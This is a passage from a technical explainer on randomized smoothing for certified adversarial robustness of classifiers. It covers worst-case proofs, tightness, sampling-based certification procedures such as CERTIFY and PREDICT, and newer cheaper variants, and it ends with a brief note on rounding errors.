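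For σ = 0.5 and a shift of length 0.5, the ratio is exp(2s − 0.5). At s = −1, on the opposite side of x from the shift, a point is about 12 times as likely to come from X as from Y. At s = 0.25, halfway between the two centres, it is equally likely to come from either. At s = 1, it is about 4.5 times as likely to come from Y as from X.

### The worst possible base classifier

Many classifiers f give class A the same share pA at x but differ in how much of that share remains at x + δ. A guarantee without assumptions about f has to hold for the classifier that loses the most, so the proof finds that classifier and computes class A's share there.

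The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies it. Suppose a statistician sees one sample and must decide whether it came from X or Y. The test may answer "Y" for a sample from X (a false alarm) only at some fixed rate. According to the lemma, the test with the highest detection rate for Y answers "Y" exactly where the ratio of Y's density to X's is highest.

To apply the lemma to smoothing, we count every answer other than A as "Y". At x, f gives such answers on a share 1 − pA of the copies, which is the false-alarm rate. The worst f gives them as often as possible at x + δ, so it is the lemma's best test.

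Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, describe the same construction as a greedy algorithm. It ranks the regions of the input space by likelihood ratio and assigns them to A one at a time, starting with those most typical of X, until A has its required share. Suppose there are only four regions:

| Region | Probability under X | Probability under Y | Ratio Y/X |
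|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

If A has a share of 0.7 at x, the worst f returns A in regions 1 and 2, and A's share at x + δ is only 0.3. A classifier that returns A in regions 1, 3 and 4 also gives A a share of 0.7 at x, but its share at x + δ is 0.8. If A had a share of 0.8 at x, the worst f would also return A in half of region 3, and A's share at x + δ would be 0.45.

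The proof of the lemma is an exchange argument. Let S be the set of all points whose ratio is at most some threshold t, with t chosen so that S has probability pA under X. Now take any f that gives A a share of at least pA at x. Compared with S, f returns A at some points outside S and fails to return it at some points inside. Measured under X, the points gained have at least as much probability as the points given up. Each gained point has a ratio above t and each lost point has a ratio of at most t, so under Y the gain is again at least as large as the loss. In symbols,

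P(f(Y) = A) − P(Y ∈ S) ≥ t · [P(f(X) = A) − P(X ∈ S)] ≥ 0

No f can therefore do worse at x + δ than the one that returns A exactly on S.

For Gaussian noise, the ratio depends only on s and rises with it, so "ratio at most t" means "s at most some value". S is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Under X, s is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so S has probability pA when its boundary is at s = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.64 from x, which is the radius from the simple formula.

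### Where the top two classes tie

Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ brings it closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖, or ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. The share that A keeps on the half-space, and therefore the least it can keep for any f, is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A rival class B can gain votes at the same time. The lemma applies to it in reverse. The most B can have at x + δ comes from a half-space on the far side, made of the points with the highest ratios, and its share there is

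Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ)

g must return A as long as A's minimum is above B's maximum. Because Φ is increasing, the two are equal when Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ = Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives R. The argument covers every class other than A, because none has a share above pB at x.

For shares of 0.6 and 0.3 with σ = 0.5, the limits move towards each other like this:

| Length of δ | Least share A can have | Largest share B can have |
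|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 0.100 | 0.521 | 0.373 |
| 0.127 | 0.500 | 0.393 |
| 0.194 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| 0.250 | 0.403 | 0.490 |

The simple formula gives a radius of 0.127, the distance at which A's probability might fall to one half. The full formula gives 0.194, because no other class's probability can reach A's at a shorter distance.

### A speed limit on the vote share

Salman and colleagues gave a shorter proof in 2019, which follows the vote share as x moves. The share itself has no convenient speed limit, but its transformed value Φ⁻¹(p) does. It changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance, whatever f is. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz. The proof has three steps:

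1. Let p be the share of some class and move x a tiny distance in a direction u. Points ahead of x become more likely and points behind it less likely. The share changes at the rate (1/σ) · E[h · (u·Z)], where Z is the noise in units of σ, and h is 1 where f returns the class and 0 elsewhere.
2. For a fixed share p, this rate is highest when f returns the class on the points that lie farthest ahead in direction u. Those points form a half-space again. The rate is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.
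3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying it by the highest rate cancels φ and leaves 1/σ.

Moving the input by δ can lower Φ⁻¹ of A's share by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of B's share by at most the same amount. The classes can't tie until these two changes together close the gap Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), which requires ‖δ‖ to be at least R. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, so with σ = 0.5, the input must move at least 0.64 before a class with a share of 0.9 falls to one half.

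Transforming the shares with Φ⁻¹ gives a larger certified radius than limiting how fast the untransformed shares can change. Salman and colleagues derive such a limit of √(2/π)/σ, or 0.80/σ, per unit of distance. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and σ = 0.5, it certifies a radius of only 0.25. Step 2 gives a better constant of 0.40/σ, the height of the bell curve at its peak, which doubles the radius to 0.50. But a constant limit does not account for the fact that shares near 1 can only change slowly. Even with the better constant, a unanimous vote would certify a radius of at most 1.25σ, while the radius from Φ⁻¹ has no upper limit.

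The proof only requires h to lie between 0 and 1, so it also covers a smoothed classifier that averages the network's scores instead of counting votes, with average scores in place of pA and pB. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers are built to limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. Smoothing produces a classifier with such a limit without changing the original network, which may have none.

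### Why the vote shares can't prove more

Could a cleverer proof certify a larger ball from the same votes? Cohen and colleagues showed that it couldn't. For every δ longer than R, they construct a base classifier that has exactly the shares pA and pB at x and for which g no longer returns A at x + δ. It returns A on the near half-space from the proof, B on the far one, and other classes in the gap between them. (The construction requires pA + pB ≤ 1, so that the half-spaces don't overlap. Actual vote shares always satisfy this.)

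This property is called tightness. Someone who knows only the vote shares can't rule out this classifier, so they can't certify any δ longer than R. The changes they can certify are those in the l2 ball of radius R, apart from ties at its edge.

Tightness means that no radius larger than R can be guaranteed for all classifiers that share the same votes. The exact robust radius of the classifier in use can be much larger. In the slab example, the slab is so thin that at most 1.6% of the votes come from inside it, wherever x moves. If f is right everywhere outside the slab, g never changes its prediction, but the certified radius is only 1.08.

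Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, if one class fills a slab 0.66 thick centred on x and σ = 0.5, that class gets 49.1% of the votes at x and no more anywhere else. So g returns the outside class everywhere, but that class's share at x is only 50.9%, which certifies a radius of 0.012.

Certifying a larger radius requires more information about f than its vote shares at x. Lee and colleagues obtained tighter certificates for decision trees by using the tree structure of f. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) instead considers the votes of f under additional noise distributions.

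### A check on linear classifiers

We can check the certificate on a two-class linear classifier f, whose exact robust radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂. Adding noise ε to x adds w·ε to the score w·x + b. This term is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. More than half of the noisy copies therefore stay on the same side of the boundary as x, and the smoothed classifier g gives the same answer as f everywhere.

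The share of copies that stay on that side is

pA = Φ( |w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖₂) )

Putting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) cancels both Φ and σ, and leaves the exact distance to the boundary. For the background section's example, where that distance is 1, the numbers are:

| σ | Vote share pA | σΦ⁻¹(pA) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.841 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 2.0 | 0.691 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

For a linear classifier, more noise lowers the vote share by just enough to leave the radius unchanged. The certificate is tight because the classifier's decision region is the worst-case half-space. Smoothing has no advantage here, though. For a two-class logistic regression on gene expression, the formula for the distance to the decision boundary gives the same radius without sampling.

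### Earlier and looser bounds

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, proved the first guarantee for voting on noisy copies. Differential privacy adds enough noise to the statistics published about a database that changing one person's record hardly alters the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the input as the database and a small perturbation as the changed record. Their system, PixelDP, puts a noise layer into a neural network, runs the network many times and picks the class with the highest average score.

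The privacy guarantee limits how much the probability of any answer can change between x and x + δ. For two numbers β and γ,

P(f(X) = A) ≤ e^β · P(f(Y) = A) + γ

and the same inequality holds for class B with X and Y exchanged. A longer δ requires a larger β or γ. In the notation used here, the resulting radius is the largest value, over all β up to the smaller of 1 and ½ ln(pA/pB), of

σβ / √( 2 ln( 1.25(1 + e^β) / (pA − e^(2β) pB) ) )

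Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how different two distributions are. A parameter α > 1 selects the member of the family. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart, the divergence is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Applying f to the noisy copies can't increase it, so the vote distributions at x and x + δ differ by no more than that. Li and colleagues then worked out the smallest divergence at which the winning class can change:

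−ln( 1 − pA − pB + 2 · [ (pA^(1−α) + pB^(1−α)) / 2 ]^(1/(1−α)) )

With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and α = 1.5, this is about 0.80. For σ = 0.5, the divergence between the clouds is 3‖δ‖², which is below 0.80 when ‖δ‖ is below 0.516. Other values of α don't noticeably increase the radius.

The three bounds for pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 are:

| Bound | What it uses to compare the two clouds | Certified radius |
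|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | privacy inequality | 0.195 |
| Li and colleagues | Rényi divergence | 0.516 |
| Cohen and colleagues | density ratio at every point | 0.641 |

All three rows use the same classifier, noise and votes, so the radius more than triples purely because of better mathematics. Both earlier bounds reduce the difference between the clouds to one or two numbers and allow for any pair of distributions that fits those numbers. The Neyman–Pearson argument uses the actual Gaussian clouds, so it doesn't have to allow for other distributions. The privacy bound also can't certify more than 0.57σ, even with a unanimous vote, because β can't exceed 1.

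### Why Gaussian noise goes with the l2 norm

The density of Gaussian noise depends only on the l2 distance from its centre, so the noise has the same distribution in every direction. Shifting it by (3, 0, −4) or by (5, 0, 0) leaves the same overlap with the original, because both shifts have an l2 length of 5. The worst-case share therefore depends on the shift δ only through ‖δ‖₂, and the radius is the same in every direction.

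Other noise distributions can be used to certify robustness in other norms. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, so (3, 0, −4) has an l1 norm of 7. The density of Laplace noise depends only on the l1 distance from its centre, and both Lecuyer and colleagues and Li and colleagues used this noise to certify l1 balls. For Laplace noise of scale λ, Li and colleagues derived a radius of −λ ln(1 − pA + pB), which is 1.61λ when pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Lee and colleagues certified the l0 norm for inputs with a finite set of allowed values. Their noise keeps each coordinate with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with another allowed value at random.

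*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reports that Gaussian noise gives the best l2 certificates but poor l1 certificates, while uniform noise does the opposite.

### Adding the gradient of g

Besides the shares, the votes at x give the gradient of A's share, meaning the direction in which it rises fastest as x moves and how fast it rises. In 2020, Mohapatra and colleagues derived an l2 certificate from the share and the gradient together. Levine, Kumar and colleagues independently derived the same certificate that year in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*.

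The gradient helps because it can rule out the worst case. If f is a half-space, the share has the steepest gradient that its value permits, φ(Φ⁻¹(pA))/σ. A measured gradient below that maximum proves that f isn't a half-space. The new worst case returns A in a slice between two parallel boundaries, with other classes on both sides. Let the boundaries lie w₁ standard deviations ahead of x and w₂ standard deviations along the same line, where w₂ is negative if the boundary is behind x. They have to match the measured share and the measured gradient length G:

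Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = pA

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σG

The certified radius is then σr, where r is the shift that brings A's share down to one half:

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = 0.5

For σ = 0.5 the radius changes as follows:

| Vote share pA | Gradient, as a fraction of its maximum | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.34 |

The gain is largest when the vote share is low and its gradient is small, but few inputs meet both conditions. On a two-dimensional dataset, Levine and colleagues found noticeable gains mainly for points near the middle of a class that had the other class on several sides. The vote share at these points is near a local maximum, so its gradient is small. Elsewhere, the ordinary certificates already reached nearly to the decision boundary. The thick slab is an extreme example of a small gradient. Its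 certified radius rises from 0.012 to about 0.10, although the exact radius is infinite.

A zero gradient doesn't help more because it only requires the votes against A to balance. They can balance by splitting evenly between two opposite sides, which leaves half of them on the side δ points toward. The l2 certificate from share and gradient is also tight, meaning no better proof could give a larger radius from the same two measurements, so Levine and colleagues describe the small gains as a fundamental negative result.

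Mohapatra and colleagues looked at the whole region certified using the gradient and found larger gains. The region extends farthest in the direction in which A's share rises and least in the opposite direction. The l2 radius is the shortest distance to the region's edge, so it misses most of the added volume. For a linear classifier, for example, the gradient is at its maximum and the l2 radius doesn't grow at all, but the certified region grows from a ball to the entire half-space on A's side of the boundary.

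This extra volume matters when only some changes are possible. When Mohapatra and colleagues allowed changes only to the red values of colour images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose substantially, while the gain for unrestricted l2 changes was marginal. The same calculation would apply to changes limited to a chosen set of genes.

Measuring the gradient takes many more noisy copies than measuring the share. The base classifier returns only labels, so the program has to estimate the gradient by averaging the noise vectors that produced the answer A. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, a useful estimate of the whole gradient takes 10 billion copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The number grows in proportion to the dimension, so a vector of 20,000 genes would need around 65 billion. The l2 radius requires only the gradient's length, and their estimator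 of the length needs a number of copies that grows with the square root of the dimension. Levine and colleagues instead changed the smoothing to a variant called Gaussian dipole smoothing, for which the number of copies doesn't depend explicitly on the dimension. It improved the certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet slightly.

In principle, a certificate could also use the second derivative, the third and so on. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that, under Gaussian smoothing, the derivatives of any vote share at the single point x determine that share everywhere, so knowing all of them would be enough to certify the exact region in which A keeps more than half of the votes. In their experiments, they used no derivatives beyond the first.

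## Certifying from a finite number of votes

The radius formula uses the vote share pA, which a program can only estimate when f is a neural network. Computing pA exactly would require knowing f's output at every input the noise can produce. With 20,000 genes, even a grid with two values per gene has 2^20,000 points, far too many to check.

Random sampling works because its error doesn't depend on the input's dimension. If a class's true share of the votes is p, its observed share in n votes has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.99 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.003, whether the input has ten coordinates or 20,000.

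The observed share can't simply replace pA, though. It is too high about half the time, which makes the radius too large. If all ten votes agree, the observed share is 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius. A certificate therefore needs a lower bound that rarely exceeds pA.

### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues named their procedure CERTIFY. With their usual settings of n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, it works like this:

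1. Add n₀ random noise vectors to x, run f on the noisy copies and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
3. Draw n new noise vectors, run f again and count only the candidate's votes, k.
4. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's true share from k and n. The bound may exceed the true share with probability at most α.
5. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

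The lower bound in step 4 comes from a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the candidate's true share is p, its number of votes out of n follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The lower bound is the value of p at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of votes, k, is exactly α. For example, if the candidate gets 990 of 1,000 votes and α is 0.001, the lower bound is 0.976. With that true share, the probability of 990 or more votes is 0.001, and with any smaller share it is lower.

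With probability at least 1 − α, the bound is no higher than the candidate's true share. When this holds and the bound exceeds one half, the guarantee follows from the radius theorem, which allows a lower bound in place of pA.

A wrong guess in step 2 usually makes CERTIFY abstain rather than issue a false certificate. A class that isn't the true winner has a share of at most one half, so a correct lower bound on that share can't exceed one half. The first sample can therefore be small. Cohen and colleagues also found that f tends to give most of its votes to one class, which makes the winner easy to identify.

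### Why the candidate needs a fresh count

Reusing the first sample for the count would invalidate the guarantee. The class with the most votes in a sample is more likely than the others to have gained extra votes by chance, so its count tends to overstate its true share.

Suppose two classes each have a share of almost exactly half. For a class chosen in advance, the lower bound exceeds one half with probability about α. If the program picks the winner and computes the bound from the same votes, it issues a false certificate whenever either class's bound would exceed one half by chance, which happens with probability about 2α. Computing the bound from a fresh sample keeps the probability at about α, because the class is fixed before those votes are counted.

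### How the radius depends on the number of votes

The table shows what CERTIFY returns when 99% of the votes go to the candidate, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Votes n | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.9865 | 1.106 |
| 100,000 | 0.9890 | 1.145 |
| exact share of 0.99 | 0.9900 | 1.163 |

A thousand votes give 85% of the radius that the exact share would give, and increasing the number a hundredfold adds 13 percentage points. Computing time rises in proportion to the number of votes. With 100,000 votes, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card from 2018. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours.

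More votes matter most when f is nearly unanimous. Even if all n votes agree, the true share may be slightly below 1. With a true share of p, the probability of n agreeing votes is pⁿ, so the lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = α:

lower bound = α^(1/n), and the largest possible radius = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001 this ceiling rises slowly:

| Votes n, all for one class | Lower bound on pA | Largest possible radius |
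|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. The number of votes therefore limits the radius that can be certified, which explains why certified accuracy in published results falls gradually with the radius and then drops abruptly to zero.

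With 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5, no radius above 1.91 can be certified. Cohen and colleagues' summary of their ImageNet results is therefore wrong to list σ = 0.5 as the noise level for the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0. Their detailed results give 0% for σ = 0.5 at that radius and 19% for σ = 1.0, so the corresponding accuracy on unperturbed images is 44%, not 57%.

Part of the ceiling comes from the Clopper–Pearson method. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) points out that the method is conservative. A count takes one of only n + 1 values, so there are only n + 1 possible lower bounds, and for most true shares the failure probability is below α. With 100 votes, any true share above 0.93 has a failure probability of zero, because no count produces a bound that high.

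Voráček's remedy is to draw a random number w uniformly between 0 and 1 and use it to pick a point between two neighbouring Clopper–Pearson bounds. If all n votes agree, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n). For 1,000 votes and w = 0.5, this raises the largest radius from 2.46σ to 2.50σ. With this random draw, the failure probability is exactly α, and Voráček proved that no other valid method gives tighter bounds. However, the same votes can produce different radii on different runs. Rarely, the vote is unanimous and w is below α, so the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. These cases count towards the failures that α permits.

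### PREDICT: a class without a radius

Users often need only the class g(x), without a radius. For this, Cohen and colleagues' second procedure, PREDICT, draws n votes and either returns a class or abstains. If the two classes with the most votes were equally likely, their votes would split like tosses of a fair coin. PREDICT returns the leading class only if a two-sided test rejects that possibility at level α. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is then at most α.

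With 100 votes shared between two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it has at least 67 votes. It abstains if the split is 60 to 40, but returns the leader if the split is 600 to 400. PREDICT doesn't need a separate sample to pick the candidate class, because its test accounts for choosing the leader after seeing the votes.

One procedure can return a class when the other abstains. If the top class gets 450 votes out of 1,000 and the runner-up gets 200, PREDICT returns the top class, but CERTIFY abstains because the top class's share isn't above one half.

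Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

| Votes n | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

A prediction with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds. Most of the abstentions at that setting were on images that g misclassifies, so increasing the number of votes to 10,000 raised the share of correct answers by only four percentage points. Almost all the wrong labels in the table are errors of g itself, which PREDICT reproduced.

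### What the failure probability covers

For one input, CERTIFY issues a false certificate with probability at most α over its random draws of noise vectors. In a million runs on the same input with α = 0.001, at most about 1,000 would return a radius larger than the true class probabilities under noise justify.

The failure probability α is the chance that sampling produces a lower bound that is too high, not the share of perturbations that succeed. When the bound is correct, no perturbation inside the radius changes g's answer. When it is too high, the radius is usually only slightly larger than the true vote shares justify, and g may still be stable throughout the ball, because the exact robust radius often exceeds what the vote shares can prove. Since α accounts only for sampling error, the certified answer can still be wrong, and a programming mistake can still invalidate the certificate.

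As Voráček notes, confidence intervals do not guarantee anything about an individual result after the fact. A finished certificate is either true or false, and the 99.9% refers to the reliability of the procedure that produced it.

Running CERTIFY on 2,000 inputs with α = 0.001 produces at most two false certificates on average. If each run had the full 0.001 probability of failure and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86%. The limit of two depends on the number of inputs tested, including those on which CERTIFY abstains. If it abstained on 1,800 of them, an average of two false certificates could still be among the remaining 200.

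By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure in a batch is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. For 2,000 inputs, setting α = 0.001/2,000, or 0.0000005, for each run therefore keeps the probability of any failure at or below 0.001. This stricter α reduces the radius only slightly, from 1.145 to 1.135 with 99% of 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5. The largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify falls from 3.81σ to 3.62σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy barely depends on α.

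By the same reasoning, running CERTIFY ten times on one input and keeping the largest radius raises the failure probability to as much as 10α.

A published certified accuracy can also include a few false certificates. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for this. If CERTIFY returned the right class with a radius of at least r on a fraction a of m test inputs, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those inputs is at least

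(1/(1 − α)) · ( a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) )

The reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet came from 500 images. With ρ = 0.001, the formula lowers this to 48.0%, so false certificates account for at most one percentage point. This correction applies only to those images, and the choice of images adds a separate, larger uncertainty.

### Stopping as soon as the votes suffice

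CERTIFY draws 100,000 votes even if the first 100 make the outcome obvious. It can't check the Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote and stop when the result is favorable, because each check is another chance for the bound to be too high.

Voráček solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every vote, and the probability that at least one of these intervals misses the true share is at most α. The program can therefore stop after any vote, or continue if the votes so far are inconclusive.

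One construction updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, and allows the k-th update a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). By the union bound, the probability that any update fails is at most α, however long the sampling continues.

The other construction imagines a bet on each vote. To test whether the share could be p, a gambler starts with one unit of money. After H votes for A out of t, the gambler bets a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money that the next vote will go to A, and the rest that it won't. A correct bet on A returns 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet against A returns 1/(1 − p) times the stake. These payouts are fair if the true share is p. In that case, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If it does reach 1/α, the program rules out p.

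For example, if p = 0.5, α = 0.001 and every vote goes to A, the gambler has 660 units after 12 votes and 1,270 after 13, so the program can rule out a share of one half after 13 votes. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need 10 unanimous votes. The program needs three more because it is allowed to stop at any time.

Voráček tested both constructions on CIFAR-10 by asking whether each image could be certified at a given radius. The table shows the average number of votes needed for a decision. The comparison method checks at four fixed sample sizes and allots a quarter of α to each check.

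| Radius | Four fixed checks | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

The guarantee is as strong as CERTIFY's and still applies to each input separately. Testing whether the radius is at least r takes fewer votes than finding the largest radius, because it is an easier question. Inputs whose certified radius is close to r still need many votes. Measuring the share itself precisely also takes many. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 took about 200,000 votes on average with either construction.

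### Counting the runner-up separately

CERTIFY uses the simple radius formula, so it can't certify a class with less than half of the votes. The full formula can, but it needs an upper bound on the share of every other class. With c classes, the union bound leaves a failure probability of only α/c for each of these bounds, which is 0.000001 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet when α = 0.001.

Some earlier work used α/2 because the formula contains only two shares. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows by a counterexample that this is wrong. The program picks the runner-up class only after computing all the bounds, and any of them could have failed.

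Delattre and colleagues' class partitioning method reduces the number of bounds by grouping classes. It uses a first sample of 100 votes to form the groups, then computes a bound for each group from a fresh sample. Suppose the first sample gives 45 votes to A, 20 to B, 12 to C, 9 to D and 14 to all the others combined. A and B each form their own group, and the rest start as one group with 35 votes. Since 35 is more than B's 20, the method moves the largest class, C, into its own group, which leaves 23. That is still more than 20, so it does the same with D, which leaves 14, and stops. There are five groups, so each bound gets α/5 instead of α/1,000. Delattre and colleagues typically ended up with three to five groups.

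If A then gets 4,500 of 10,000 new votes and B gets 2,000, the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is about 0.155. The full correction, which uses α/1,000 for each bound, would give 0.147. The difference is small because the bounds depend only weakly on α. CERTIFY would abstain because A has less than half of the votes, and most of the benefit comes from being able to certify such a class.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method roughly matched the better of the two older approaches, which was CERTIFY's when the votes were concentrated on one class and separate bounds for all classes when high noise spread the votes out. The guarantee for each input is the same as CERTIFY's. When nearly all votes go to one class, splitting α among several bounds gives a slightly smaller radius than CERTIFY's. The paper also proposes a larger radius based on how smoothly f itself changes, but it relies on an estimate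 of f's smoothness and is not a certificate.

### Predicting the vote with a second network

Both approaches still run f many times on each new input. In *RRISE* (June 2026), Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues instead run f in advance, on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image, and record the vote shares. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image. For a new image, a single run of the surrogate gives an estimate q of the winner's vote share.

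The estimate can be too high, so it needs a safety margin. Park and colleagues obtain one by conformal calibration, a technique that measures a model's errors on held-out examples to limit its errors on future ones:

1. Run the surrogate on M held-out inputs and record the estimated share of the class it predicts for each.
2. For the same class, draw real votes and compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which may fail with probability β.
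3. Subtract the lower bound from the estimate to see by how much the surrogate overestimated.
4. Choose a margin m large enough to cover all but a fraction γ of these differences, with a small correction for the size of the held-out set.

The certified radius of a new input is σΦ⁻¹(q − m) if q − m is above one half. The failure probability is at most β + γ.

Unlike CERTIFY's α, this probability is an average over inputs as well as over noise, so certificates for a particular kind of input may be wrong much more often than the average. It also holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

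Park and colleagues compared the share of test images that each method classified correctly and certified with any positive radius:

| Dataset | 10,000 votes per image | One run of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% |

The differences are under one percentage point, but both columns allow a failure probability of 0.25, compared with the usual 0.001. A certificate that may be false for one input in four is a weak guarantee. Stricter settings need a larger margin, which shrinks the radii, and more data, because a γ of 0.001 requires at least 999 held-out inputs. The margin also caps the radius at Φ⁻¹(0.98)σ, or 2.05σ, when m = 0.02.

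Preparing the training data takes so much computation that the surrogate uses less overall than drawing 10,000 votes per input only after 50,000 to 100,000 new inputs. Compared with methods that stop sampling early, it needs between about 165,000 and 425,000 inputs to save computation. RRISE therefore suits a service that certifies a constant stream of similar inputs. In a study with a few thousand samples, it would never save as much computation as preparing the training data used.

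### Approving inputs with a single noisy copy

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski also accept an average guarantee, but they don't train a new network. Their method, ProxC, adds one noise vector to the input, runs the classifier once and approves the input if the predicted class's score is above a threshold set for one radius r. ProxC guarantees that, on average over many future inputs, at most 5% are approved even though a perturbation within r has changed their prediction.

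To find the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs. Only inputs that fail the full certificate can lead to false approvals, so they choose the lowest threshold that approves few enough of these. A perturbation can raise the chance of approval, so the calibration has to aim below 5%. The target follows from the same half-space argument as the radius theorem:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

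For σ = 0.5, the target rate is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.41% at r = 0.5 and 0.083% at r = 0.75. With n calibration inputs, the method can't verify a rate below 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.083% requires more than 1,200 inputs. With 500 or fewer calibration inputs, no threshold is valid at r = 0.75.

The ImageNet results with σ = 0.5 show the same decline with the radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy, 2,000 votes | Certified accuracy, ProxC | Measured false approvals |
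|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

Approval takes one run of the classifier, and the label takes 50 more, one for each noisy copy in the vote. The total is 51 runs instead of 2,000. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a combination that runs the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects an input. At radius 0.14 it approved 72% of the images, compared with 70% for the full certificate alone, and needed 829 runs on average. It can approve more images only because the method allows some false approvals.

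The 5% limit applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs. At radius 0.5, ProxC approves only 29% of inputs, so under the guarantee alone, up to about one in six approvals could be false, although the measured rate was far lower. The rate can also exceed 5% in a single class or with an unlucky calibration set; it was 5.8% in one test with a larger network. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

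### Rounding errors

Rounding can make a computed radius too large, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* shows that an attacker can exploit this. The attacker finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary, moves the input by almost exactly the computed radius, and then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers until one changes the classifier's answer.

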